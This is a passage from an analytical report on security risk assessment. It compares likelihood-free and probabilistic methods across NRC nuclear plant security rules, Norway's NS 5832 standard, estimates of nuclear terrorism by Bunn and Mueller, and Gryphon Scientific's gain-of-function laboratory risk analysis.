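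The NRC has a point, because a plant has less reason to rig an exercise it cannot fail. But an exercise without a result is less useful for estimating the probability of neutralisation. A count like 30 out of 33 is one of the few checks on that estimate, and the NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer include such a count.

The attackers in the exercises may change too. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes a staff plan to score each scenario and cap how many features of the design basis threat it can use at once. Under such a cap, the mock attackers might have the truck or help from an employee, but not both. The staff wanted to focus on the "most probable attributes" and to keep the attacks reasonable for a private security force to defend against. DOE already has a similar scoring system for its own exercises.

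This has a practical justification, since a very complicated exercise may test the referees more than the guards. However, it brings likelihood back into a method designed to do without it, and lets the defenders' strength influence the attack used to test them. If attackers learn which combinations the plants no longer practise against, those combinations could become more attractive.

### The proposed security rule

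In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting its security rules. Plants must now prevent serious damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prevent a release of radiation that exceeds set doses. The NRC says that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage, and that the new goal would also suit reactors without a conventional core.

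A plant that adopted the new goal would look for "achievable target sets", which are target sets that the attacker in the design basis threat could destroy without anyone then being able to prevent a release above the limits. A plant that had none, even assuming no guards, alarms or operator action, would be exempt from most of the main security rule for reactors. Although the NRC calls this approach risk-informed, the test is still a vulnerability analysis, because it does not depend on how likely an attack is.

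Lyman objects that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without the NRC counting it as sabotage, because radiation doses outside the plant would be low enough. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how well anyone can predict the release. The containment building may hold in an accident, but attackers might be able to damage it as well.

The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. Plants could rely partly or wholly on the police, although relying only on outside forces would need the NRC's prior approval. At the invented site, the attackers need 8 minutes, so relying on police who take 20 minutes to arrive would reduce the probability of interruption to zero under the formula. Such police could replace guards only at a plant whose barriers or design would delay the attackers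 for more than 20 minutes.

Guards would do two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that the plants' training programmes are mature enough for this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns the proposal as a way to save the owners money, but welcomes its stronger protection for some reactor fuels that are more highly enriched, which terrorists might want for a bomb.

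As of September 2026, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and spent fuel storage, would save about $45 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. If a successful attack on a reactor would cost, for example, $100 billion, the saving is worthwhile only if the changes add less than about 1 in 2,200 to the yearly chance of a successful attack on any US plant. The NRC expects security to remain adequate and Lyman expects it to get much worse, but a method that leaves out the chance of an attack cannot show whether the increase would exceed 1 in 2,200.

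## Norway's security standard that leaves likelihood out

US nuclear weapons sites leave out the chance of an attack because nobody has a sound way to estimate it. Norway made the same omission in a national standard that any organisation could use, including an ordinary office. Its standards body, Standard Norge, already had a general risk assessment standard, *NS 5814:2008*, which defined risk as a combination of the likelihood and consequences of an unwanted event. In November 2014 it published NS 5832, which covers only deliberate acts and defines security risk as the relation between a threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat. The likelihood of a scenario was left out on purpose.

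Norwegians call the newer approach the three-factor model, after asset value, threat and vulnerability. The US formula of threat × vulnerability × consequence uses similar factors, but it multiplies probabilities, while NS 5832 contains no arithmetic. The National Security Authority, the Police Directorate and the Police Security Service introduced the model in a 2010 guide to protection against terrorism. The model's supporters worried that grading scenarios by likelihood puts rare catastrophes so low on the list that nobody prepares for them. They also wanted security staff to analyse their own organisations, since much of the job until then had been following detailed rules.

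The Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, which had assessed the security of important buildings since 2002, used both standards. It paid the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to compare them. The resulting report, Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues' *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger* (2015), covers ways of assessing the risk of deliberate acts.

### One building, two assessments

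Both of the agency's methods began with a small team listing what the organisation had to protect, considering who might attack it and how, and examining the defences. Suppose the team is assessing a ministry building with 300 staff and some confidential papers, on a street where anyone can park. It chooses two scenarios, a truck bomb in the street and the theft of papers.

Under NS 5814, the agency graded consequences from 1 to 5, with mass deaths scoring 5 and the loss of confidential papers scoring 3. It also graded likelihood from 1 to 5, based on the attackers' intentions and abilities, gaps in the defences, past events and trend reports. The likelihood grades were judgements rather than calculated frequencies. The team might give the bomb a 2, because the street is open but no known group is planning an attack, and the theft a 4, because spies have tried it at other ministries.

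The team then places both scenarios on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. Each organisation chose its own colours for the grid, according to the risks it was willing to accept. If this ministry colours the boxes by multiplying the two grades, the bomb scores 2 × 5 = 10 and the theft scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the theft comes first. With a likelihood grade of 3, the bomb would have scored 15 and come first. It is hard to see how anyone could defend choosing a 2 over a 3.

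Under NS 5832, the team rates three factors in words. For the threat, the 2010 guide suggested asking whether a potential attacker is present, whether they are able and willing to attack, whether an attack has happened before, and whether anything suggests one may happen soon. For vulnerability, the team asks how far an attacker could get before somebody stopped them.

| Factor | Truck bomb | Theft of papers |
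|---|---|---|
| Value of what would be lost | Very high | Moderate |
| Threat | Low | High |
| Vulnerability | Very high | Moderate |

The team must combine the three ratings into one, on the agency's scale from negligible to very high. NS 5832 gives no rule for this. A team that gives most weight to the 300 lives and the open street might rate the bomb high and the theft moderate, and recommend closing the street. Another team might rate the bomb only moderate because the threat is low, which would give both scenarios the same rating. Whether the two standards lead to different decisions therefore depends largely on how the team combines the ratings.

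Busmundrud and colleagues also objected to the wording of the definition. The Norwegian word for "relation" can also mean "ratio", and if risk were threat divided by vulnerability, a building with weaker defences would have a lower risk. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but any security officer is unlikely to read the definition that way.

### The 2015 comparison

The researchers studied the two standards, the academic literature, and guides from several countries and international organisations. They also visited the British agency for protecting infrastructure, which told them that the choice of standard mattered less than having the right people in the working group. Between November 2014 and January 2015, they interviewed nine people by telephone for 40 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included risk academics, government security officials, and the leaders of the groups that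 wrote the new standards.

The researchers saw only a few real assessments, because most are sensitive or secret, and they did not test whether buildings assessed under one standard were better protected than those assessed under the other. Their report is therefore better evidence about the logic of the two methods than about how well they work.

The researchers agreed with the supporters of NS 5832 that past frequencies are of little use. They illustrated this with bank robbery, a deliberate crime with far more data than terrorism. Norwegian bank branches suffered 154 robberies from 1999 to 2012, and the researchers used these to estimate that a branch had between a 0.15 and a 2.4 percent chance of being robbed in a given year. For a bank with 140 branches, the chance of at least one robbery the next year was therefore between 20 and 97 percent. They thought an informed guess would have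 been about as useful.

The range is wide mainly because the number of robberies changed so much, from 32 in 1999 to 1 in 2006. More branches would not have made it much narrower. For planned jihadist attacks in Europe, a similar calculation gave a range of 2 to 20 a year.

But the researchers recommended keeping likelihood in a "knowledge-based" form, which is a degree of belief, like Kaplan and Garrick's probability, but may be expressed in words. They found such a judgement necessary and unavoidable in any assessment of deliberate acts, including one that follows NS 5832.

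They identified three points at which likelihood enters the three-factor model unstated. First, the team considers only the threats it can imagine, and so treats the rest as impossible. It then drops some of those it has imagined because they seem far-fetched. Finally, it drops scenarios that the defences would probably stop. At the invented ministry, the team might have thought of an attack with a light aircraft full of explosives, dismissed it after a minute's discussion, and not mentioned that discussion in the written assessment.

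The second point is the strongest. The first is partly a failure of imagination, which happens under every method. The third concerns the chance that an attack succeeds, which NS 5832 allows assessors to consider. The 2010 guide provides even plainer evidence. It put the word "likelihood" in brackets after its question about whether an attack may happen soon, and it suggested labelling scenarios "most likely" and "worst case".

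As a result, likelihood has only two values: zero for any scenario the team leaves out, and the same value for every scenario it includes. Busmundrud and colleagues thought this could cause problems for managers who cannot afford to protect against everything on the list.

### The defenders' replies

Part of the dispute was about the Norwegian word *sannsynlighet*, which means both "probability" and "likelihood". Members of the group behind the new standards told the researchers that they understood it only as a frequency. Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis at the University of Stavanger, called this a straw man, because hardly anyone who knew the field would use frequencies for terrorism. Roy Stranden, who led the group that wrote NS 5832, replied that practitioners read not scientific journals but standards and handbooks, which led them to think of frequencies. Stranden's worry was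 reasonable, because NS 5814 allowed likelihood to be expressed in words or numbers but also said that frequency could take its place.

Joakim Barane, who led the group that wrote the terminology for the new standards, accepted that an analyst might call one method of attack more likely than another. He objected to making the chance of being attacked a separate factor in the risk, because security staff find that chance hard to judge and he thought it was partly irrelevant. A better word would not have resolved this objection. It is narrower than the claim that likelihood has no place in the analysis, and the researchers' finding does not refute it. A team can use likelihood to choose its scenarios without saying so and still have good reasons not to grade them by likelihood afterwards.

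Carsten Rapp, a department director at the National Security Authority, gave one such reason. An organisation knows its own assets and weaknesses and can act on them, but it knows little about its attackers and can hardly influence them. If an attack succeeds, the damage is the same whoever carried it out. Rapp therefore advised organisations not to spend much time on the attacker's identity. This is good advice for finding weaknesses but less helpful for deciding which to fix first, because the people who might bomb the ministry are not those who might steal its papers, and one group may be much more active than the other.

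Stranden thought the main strength of NS 5832 was that it starts with assets, because an organisation that begins by listing threats will list too many. Knowing what it most needs to protect lets it ignore the threats that don't matter to it. Some critics liked this too. Sissel Haugdal Jore, also of the University of Stavanger, said the model makes companies decide what they want to protect and consider an attacker who plans, but complained that it gives managers no help in setting priorities.

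The critics wanted a single picture of risk, so that a manager could compare a bombing with a fire. Barane thought this was still possible with different methods for different risks. It is, but someone has to put the results on a common scale. If the fire assessment includes a likelihood and the bomb assessment doesn't, the manager will have to judge how likely a bombing is, probably with less knowledge than the analysts had.

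### Who has to answer for an attack

Taking likelihood into account limits spending, because an improbable disaster counts for less than a probable one. This is useful to a manager with a fixed budget but awkward for officials whose job is to prevent attacks. Grading and comparing risks implies that some are acceptable, and hardly anyone will say after a successful attack that it was acceptable.

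An example from a Norwegian guide for local councils illustrates the difference. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year in each of the country's 400 municipalities. The guide puts the chance that it happens somewhere in Norway at 40 percent a year. (That figure comes from adding up the chances, which gives the average number of disasters, 0.4 a year. If disasters in different municipalities are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33 percent.) A mayor would expect to wait 1,000 years for one, but a minister responsible for the whole country would expect one every two and a half years.

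The minister would also have to pay for 400 sets of barriers instead of one, so the balance of costs and benefits is the same as for a single building. But the minister is more likely to have to explain a disaster. A security official who treats the risk to each building as negligible may be right about nearly all of them and still face an inquiry if one is attacked.

On 22 July 2011, a right-wing terrorist killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shot dead 69 at a political youth camp. The bomb badly damaged several important buildings, including the prime minister's office, and an official inquiry criticised the government for its lack of protective measures. In their next guide, *Terrorsikring* (2015), the same three agencies (Nasjonal sikkerhetsmyndighet, Politidirektoratet and Politiets sikkerhetstjeneste) wrote that the attacks had shown the need to handle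 extreme situations even without warning.

Years before the bombing, the government had decided to put certain physical security measures in place, but it had not done so. This history doesn't fit well with the intuitive argument made by opponents of likelihood, who used the bombing as an example of what happens when analysts grade such an attack as improbable. A sense that nothing would happen may have slowed the work, but an assessment under the three-factor model would have produced a recommendation, and the government had already gone further by deciding to act. The model also can't have been a response to the bombing, since the three agencies had published it the year before.

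Busmundrud and colleagues warned that NS 5814 could lead organisations to neglect rare catastrophes, and that NS 5832, which emphasises what they might lose, could lead them to buy too much protection. They did not recommend one standard over the other. They thought knowledge and an understanding of the method mattered more than the agency's choice of standard, and they urged the agency to state its uncertainty clearly under both.

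### Reconciling the definitions

In 2017 Aven, Amundrud and Flage proposed a way to reconcile the two definitions of risk. Aven had already argued in the 2014 interview that the three factors were compatible with modern risk analysis, and that NS 5814's definition was out of date. Aven defines risk as the consequences of an activity for things people value, together with the uncertainty about those consequences. In this definition, the asset is the thing of value, the threat is an uncertain future event, and vulnerability concerns what follows once the event happens. Likelihood is one way to describe the uncertainty, alongside the attacker's intentions and abilities.

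Aven added that analysts should always say how strong the knowledge behind a likelihood is. At the invented ministry, "unlikely" might mean that the police have watched every relevant group for years, or that nobody has looked. A risk matrix puts both cases in the same box. Reporting the difference would be an improvement, because if nobody has looked, the ministry has a reason to investigate before deciding anything. But if the investigation finds nothing either way, the ministry still has to decide whether to close the street, and Aven's definition gives no method for making that decision.

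### The standards today

Standard Norge has since withdrawn the 2008 edition of NS 5814 and replaced it with a 2021 edition, which it corrected in 2023. Definitions based on the new edition cover both accidents and attacks. They use "threat" for a deliberate act and "hazard" for other causes, so the general standard now has some of the vocabulary that security staff wanted.

The position of NS 5832 is less clear, but its approach is still in use. Standard Norge's *NS 5835:2024*, on protecting information in construction projects, belongs to the same series on deliberate acts. Slides for the second edition of a Norwegian textbook, *Risikoanalyse*, also use NS 5832's definition of security risk.

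The Security Act that came into force in 2019 reintroduced likelihood for the organisations that matter most to national security. *On achieving an appropriate level of security for national security purposes* (Mancini, Endregard and Askeland, 2025) explains that the act's regulations require these organisations to consider relevant threats "and associated probabilities". The act also requires the cost of a security measure to be reasonably proportionate to what it achieves, which is hard to judge without some idea of how likely an attack is. Yet official guidance tells organisations with critical assets to protect them against outsiders with "high capacity or intent", which encourages them to prepare for a strong attacker regardless of likelihood.

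Mancini and colleagues found that likelihood can even affect the value of an asset, the factor that Stranden wanted to settle first. They imagined a contractor whose system identifies stealth aircraft for the armed forces. In peacetime, when stealth aircraft have hardly ever entered Norwegian airspace, the system supplies only 0.625 percent of the military's picture of what is happening around Norway. It looks unimportant by that measure, because the defence ministry is prepared to lose up to 20 percent of the picture. The system could become critical if a hostile country began sending stealth aircraft, so the ministry must judge which crises are plausible before it can decide how much protection the system deserves.

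## Estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism

A Norwegian office can decline to grade the likelihood of an attack, but several researchers have tried to calculate the probability that terrorists will detonate a nuclear bomb, one of the worst attacks anyone plans for. Their estimates differ enormously. Because terrorists have never detonated a nuclear bomb, the estimates are a test of whether an unprecedented attack can be given a useful probability.

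### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, published the best-known calculation. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some chance. Each had a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt could take one of four routes:

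| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| A government supplies it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. Bunn gave a group that had the material a 0.4 chance of ending up with a working bomb, and then a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The rest is arithmetic:

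chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

chance per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

Bunn put the damage at $4 trillion, so the expected loss was $1.17 trillion a decade.

Bunn called these values plausible and invited readers to substitute their own. Some are based on evidence. Bunn counted three to six known attempts in 15 years, which implies a 10 to 20 percent chance of an attempt per year for each of two groups. He raised this to 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Without that increase, the estimated chance of nuclear terrorism per decade would be 11 to 21 percent.

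Much less evidence supports the success rates. Bunn knew of no confirmed terrorist attack clearly meant to steal nuclear material, and no successful insider theft that terrorists had instigated. Governments had confirmed 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but none of the known cases seemed to involve a real buyer. Buyers may be rare, or thieves who have buyers may not get caught. If the chances of getting the material and of making it into a bomb were each half what Bunn assumed, the chance of nuclear terrorism would be 8 percent per decade.

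Surveys ask specialists to estimate the overall probability directly, rather than the probability of each step. Senator Richard Lugar polled security experts in 2005 for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. Bunn reports that their average estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was, coincidentally, also 29 percent. This is weak support for the model because the question also covered attacks by governments. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, compared the survey with individual analysts' estimates for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that they differed widely. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, drew lessons from the survey for designing a better expert elicitation.

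### Twenty hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller got a far lower figure by dividing an attempt into more steps. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists 20 obstacles on what most experts consider the most likely route, building a bomb from stolen material. The terrorists have to bribe insiders who then keep quiet, carry the material across borders, equip a machine shop, hold a skilled team together in secret for months, and smuggle a bomb weighing a ton or more into the target country. Mueller gave them a 50 percent chance at each obstacle, deliberately biasing the estimate heavily in their favour. Their chance of clearing all 20 is then less than one in a million per attempt. With a one in three chance at each obstacle, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it is less than one in three billion.

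The table shows how much depends on that choice. The last column assumes Bunn's rate of six attempts a decade.

| Chance at each of 20 hurdles | Chance per attempt | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 54% |

Assuming a 50 percent chance at each of twenty hurdles makes overall success very unlikely, even if 50 percent sounds generous for a single hurdle. A group would need about an 87 percent chance at each hurdle to match Bunn's estimate of 5.6 percent per attempt. Bunn also reported that informed observers had put the chance of an attack on a major city in the next decade at anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, which corresponds to between 73 and 90 percent per hurdle. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether a group's chance of, say, keeping a team of machinists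 quiet is 73 or 90 percent.

The estimate also depends on how many hurdles are listed. If Mueller had merged his hurdles into ten larger ones and still given the terrorists a 50 percent chance at each, he would have got 1 in 1,024. A careful analyst would lower the chance at each merged hurdle to compensate, but people give a number like 50 percent to any step that sounds difficult.

### Shared causes and second tries

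Multiplying the 50 percent chances for all 20 hurdles is correct if each is the chance for a group that has already cleared every earlier hurdle, but not if each is the chance for a typical group, because the same strengths help at many hurdles. Suppose one group in ten is very competent and clears each hurdle 90 percent of the time, while the other nine each manage about 46 percent. The average at each hurdle is still 50 percent, but the chance that a group picked at random clears all 20 is about 0.1 × 0.12, or 1.2 percent. That is more than 10,000 times the chance found by multiplying the 50 percent figures. About 99 percent of the groups that clear the tenth hurdle are very competent ones, which have a 90 percent chance of clearing the eleventh.

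Succeeding at one step can also make later steps harder. Mueller expects an armed theft to start an immediate chase. He also thinks governments would probably offer large rewards once they discovered a theft, and that border staff might stop the shipment to collect them.

A group that fails at a hurdle need not give up. If it has a 50 percent chance of clearing each hurdle on one try, two independent tries raise that to 75 percent, and the chance of clearing all 20 rises to about 1 in 300. With three tries at each, the chance of clearing all 20 is 7 percent, which is higher than Bunn's figure. A group that can't recruit one machinist can look for another, but some hurdles don't allow a second try, because a courier caught at a border may expose everyone. Aum Shinrikyo kept going through years of failed attacks, so assuming one try per hurdle is too strict for at least some groups.

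Repeating the whole attempt makes less difference. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, a thousand attempts have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a success. Adding other routes to a bomb also makes less difference. Mueller thinks that getting a bomb as a gift from a government or stealing a finished one would be even harder, and adding two routes as unlikely as the first would only triple a tiny probability.

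### What the model is good for

The best case for Bunn's model is that it shows which step a policy would have to change, and by how much, whether or not the 29 percent is right. President George W. Bush had called rogue states "clearly the most likely sources" of nuclear weapons for terrorists. In Bunn's example, governments supply 0.01 of the 0.20, so blocking that route completely would only reduce the chance per attempt from 5.6 to 5.3 percent. Someone who agreed with Bush would reject the 0.05 that produces this result, so the disagreement would be about that one number. Bunn defended it by arguing that a government would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it barely controls, and would probably not survive the retaliation if anyone traced the bomb.

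Bunn also compared two hypothetical programmes. Better security at nuclear sites would halve the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut black market success by 40 percent and discourage a fifth of attempts. This would lower the chance of nuclear terrorism per decade from 29 to 14 percent. A counterterrorism campaign would remove a fifth of the groups and cut the others' chance of success by 40 percent, which Bunn calculated would lower the chance per decade to 9.4 percent. That figure seems to be an error, because the printed calculation applies the 40 percent cut to 0.034 instead of 0.056. The corrected figure is about 15 percent, which makes the two programmes roughly equal. Readers can find this error because the calculation is printed, whereas they could not check an expert's hunch this way.

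Such comparisons hardly depend on the total. If attempts were ten times rarer, the chance per decade would be 3.4 percent, and better security would still cut it by about half, to 1.5 percent.

They depend much more on whether attackers switch routes. Suppose a policy made insider theft impossible. If each route's share of attempts stayed fixed, 30 percent of attempts would still be insider thefts, all of them would fail, and the chance of getting material would drop from 0.20 to 0.11. If those groups went to the black market instead, it would drop only to 0.17. Bunn expected terrorists to choose the method most likely to work, and warned that they might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. The formula accounts for this behavior only if the analyst changes the inputs by hand.

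Deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of the total probability, though a rough one may be enough. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a decade and halves the risk. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the programme breaks even at a probability of 0.5 percent a decade, so every estimate between 1 and 50 percent supports it. If Mueller's estimate of one in a million per attempt is right, halving the risk is worth only about $11 million. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone can rule out figures as low as Mueller's.

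### Virtual risk

Downes and Hobbs (2017) argued in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, published in the European Journal of International Security, that these totals are meaningless. They took the term "virtual risk" from the risk scholar John Adams, who used it for dangers about which too little is known to settle an argument. People can sense some other dangers directly, and scientists can measure many more, such as cholera in drinking water.

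Downes and Hobbs start from Kaplan and Garrick's account of probability as a degree of belief. An analyst facing a new kind of event compares it with more familiar events whose frequencies are known. Downes and Hobbs call the difference between the new event and the familiar ones the "knowledge gap". When the gap is large, training analysts to express their beliefs as consistent probabilities doesn't help, because they still have nothing relevant to compare the event with. For example, Bunn's figures for the black market rest on Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, neither of which obtained any material. Downes and Hobbs also repeat the National Research Council's objection to DHS's event tree for bioterrorism, that terrorists' choices should be an output of the analysis.

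As evidence that the numbers mean little, they said that annual estimates range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Neither figure is annual. The low one, from Mueller, is per attempt, and the high one, from the political scientist Graham Allison, covers a decade. Allison's figure is equivalent to at least about 7 percent a year, and Mueller's to about 1 in 6 billion a year at Bunn's rate of attempts. The two still differ by a factor of several hundred million, so the correction weakens the argument only slightly.

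The argument is weaker where Downes and Hobbs use an invasion by hostile aliens as their typical example of a virtual risk. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, whereas weapons scientists know a lot about how hard it is to machine uranium, and police have caught people trying to sell it. The knowledge gap is wide at some steps toward a nuclear attack and fairly narrow at others. Downes and Hobbs partly accept this, since they recommend modeling the steps separately, for example by comparing the nuclear black market with other illegal markets. They also want groups of experts to work through a shared model and find out where they disagree. Downes and Hobbs would therefore keep most of Bunn's exercise but discard his estimate of 29 percent.

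If no total is meaningful, a government has no more reason to spend the $10 billion than to spend nothing, but it will still have to choose between them.

### The National Academies' two reports

In 2019 Congress ordered a study of how the US government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies published two reports in response, in 2023 and 2024, both titled *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*.

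In 2023 the committee concluded that answering narrower questions may be more useful to decision makers than estimating the overall risk. For example, engineers can test how likely a detector at a border crossing is to detect a given level of radiation. The committee did not reject PRA. DHS uses event trees for nuclear terrorism, and NNSA told the committee that it splits a scenario into acquiring, processing, fabricating and using the material, so that it can direct research to the least certain part. The committee was also cautious about the alternatives. Game theory requires some knowledge of what the adversary knows, wants and has. Adversarial risk analysis, a newer method, assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals and beliefs, but the committee thought it would suit a few well-known opponents, such as North Korea, better than opportunistic terrorists.

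The committee was more interested in a rough method that Martin Hellman had proposed for estimating the chance of nuclear war. Hellman starts with an upper limit of 1 percent a day, which is clearly too high, and a lower limit of one in a million a year, which he thinks is clearly too low. He then moves each limit inwards by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer rule it out, and ends up at about 1 percent a year, within a factor of ten either way. The committee thought the method deserved further study but noted that few people had tested it. It would be harder to apply to nuclear terrorism, because Mueller would not agree that the lower limit of one in a million a year is too low.

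By 2024 the committee had found few government analyses of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Officials commonly relied on leaders' judgement informed by intelligence, or on a worst-case or most-likely scenario. The committee objected to the first approach because intelligence agencies do not study how adversaries react to US plans and seldom assess US vulnerabilities. It objected to the second because a plan built on one or two scenarios may miss a rare catastrophe that a wider set would have revealed. The second objection also applies to a vulnerability analysis that assumes a single attacker, as at the weapons sites, and to a PRA whose users look only at the most likely scenario.

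The committee also warned against putting too much detail in a scenario, because each added detail makes the scenario less likely. This objection applies to some of Mueller's hurdles. For instance, a group that stole material close to its workshop would not need to make a long journey over unfamiliar terrain.

### Imagined attackers

Leaving likelihood out of the analysis altogether is also risky. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, complained that analysts who begin with a weakness have to invent an attacker to exploit it. As people repeat the scenario, they come to think of it as possible, then probable, and finally imminent.

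Mueller's best example is the Royal Navy, which could use its submarine missiles at any time to kill millions of Americans, far more than any terrorist group could. A strict vulnerability analysis would rank this danger near the top. Americans sensibly ignore it because they think Britain won't attack, which is a judgement of likelihood.

Overestimating the threat can also cause harm. Mueller blames fear of an Iraqi bomb for sanctions and then a war, which together probably killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bunn, who worried much more about nuclear terrorism than Mueller did, also thought that the idea of hostile states arming terrorists was fundamental to the case for that war. Moore argues in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that exaggerating the threat encourages extreme policies and distracts officials from the routine work of securing nuclear material.

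The charge of inventing attackers is fair against speculation about who might attack, but weaker against inspections of the sites. Bunn noted that some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. This criticism doesn't depend on an invented attacker, because the fence would not stop an ordinary gang of thieves. The assumed attacker matters more as the defences improve. Anyone who wants a site to withstand fifty trained soldiers instead of five should have to explain why an attack by fifty is plausible.

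Mueller and Stewart (2010), in *Hardly Existential*, went further and argued that the risk from terrorism is low enough to be acceptable under criteria that many regulators use. Their argument is a useful check on spending against ordinary attacks, but it is less useful for nuclear terrorism, because no terrorist has yet killed anyone with a nuclear bomb, and a single bomb could kill more people than all past terrorist attacks combined.

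### Decades without an attack

Warnings of nuclear terrorism have a poor record. In the early 1970s the physicist Theodore Taylor called the problem immediate and thought that in ten or fifteen years it might be too late to stop terrorists from making a few bombs. But the absence of an attack in the twenty years since Bunn's article is only weak evidence that his estimate was too high. If the chance was 3.4 percent a year throughout, the probability of no attack in that time was 0.966^20, or 50 percent. Someone who thought in 2006 that Bunn and Mueller were equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller by about two to one.

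Years without an attack are stronger evidence against the highest estimates. An article from NDU Press (2018) describes the investor Warren Buffett's view that a nuclear terrorist attack is virtually inevitable. (Buffett did not let his companies insure against such an attack.) The article illustrates this view with a 10 percent chance each year, which comes to almost 100 percent over 50 years. At that rate, the probability of 20 years without an attack is only 12 percent. The years before the late 1980s are much less informative because, in Bunn's view, probably no group then had both the desire for a nuclear weapon and any chance of getting one.

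The absence of an attack also doesn't show why there hasn't been one. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says it is "no accident" that the world has been spared a nuclear attack, and credits deterrence, arms control and other preventive efforts. If better security had lowered the chance to 14 percent a decade soon after 2006, as in Bunn's example, the probability of 20 years without an attack would have been 74 percent. One would therefore expect no attack whether the danger was always tiny or was serious and governments reduced it. Governments could safely cut the security budget only if the danger was always tiny.

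Evidence about the early steps toward an attack would help more. Mueller cites a computer al Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan in 2001, which showed that the group had set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mainly for crude chemical work. This supports Mueller's view, but only for one group at one time. The 18 seizures support Bunn's worry that nuclear material leaks. Bunn's rate implies about 12 serious attempts since 2006, even if none came close to an explosion. If intelligence agencies had looked hard and found only one or two, they would have good reason to lower Bunn's estimate.

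## Research on dangerous pathogens: accidents calculated, misuse judged

People who work with dangerous pathogens have accidents every year, and a few of them fall ill, so analysts can learn something about accidental releases from experience. But the chance that someone will release a pathogen on purpose is about as hard to estimate as the chance of nuclear terrorism. In 2015 and 2016, a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific assessed both dangers for the same kinds of US laboratory, using a different method for each.

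Gryphon's risk-benefit analysis examined gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties, for example to learn what might arise naturally. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some of this work on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much US medical research, then hired Gryphon for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The results went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which was advising the government on what to fund.

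### Calculating accidents

Rocco Casagrande led the study. As Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the accident calculation multiplied three quantities:

risk = P(infection outside containment) × P(outbreak escapes local control) × consequences of a global outbreak

Gryphon estimated the first with fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to the combinations of mistakes and breakdowns that could cause it. It estimated the second by simulating outbreaks in which each infected person infects a random number of others while health officials try to stop the spread. It used larger epidemic models for the third. Laboratory staff told the team how often they did each procedure and how much material they handled. Even for the most contagious viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority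 of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

The weakest numbers were those for human error, which Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, described as the largest part of the accident risk. In one scenario, the chance that a person would respond wrongly to a failed exhaust fan's alarm was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. But they found only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories, and it concerned animal bites. They borrowed the other rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power, and no one knows whether scientists at a bench make mistakes as often as reactor operators.

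Records of past accidents did not fill the gap. At a 2014 symposium, summarised in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), a government official presented US data for 2005 to 2012 on the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Laboratories reported 1,059 releases, which potentially exposed 3,780 workers. Ten workers became infected, and there was no evidence that any of them infected members of the public.

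It is reassuring that none of the ten infections spread to the public, but ten are too few to show much. If each had a 1 in 4 chance of spreading, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that none did. The count may also be too low, since another speaker at the symposium warned that laboratories around the world under-report infections and that people recognise the cause of only about a fifth of them.

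### Ten times what?

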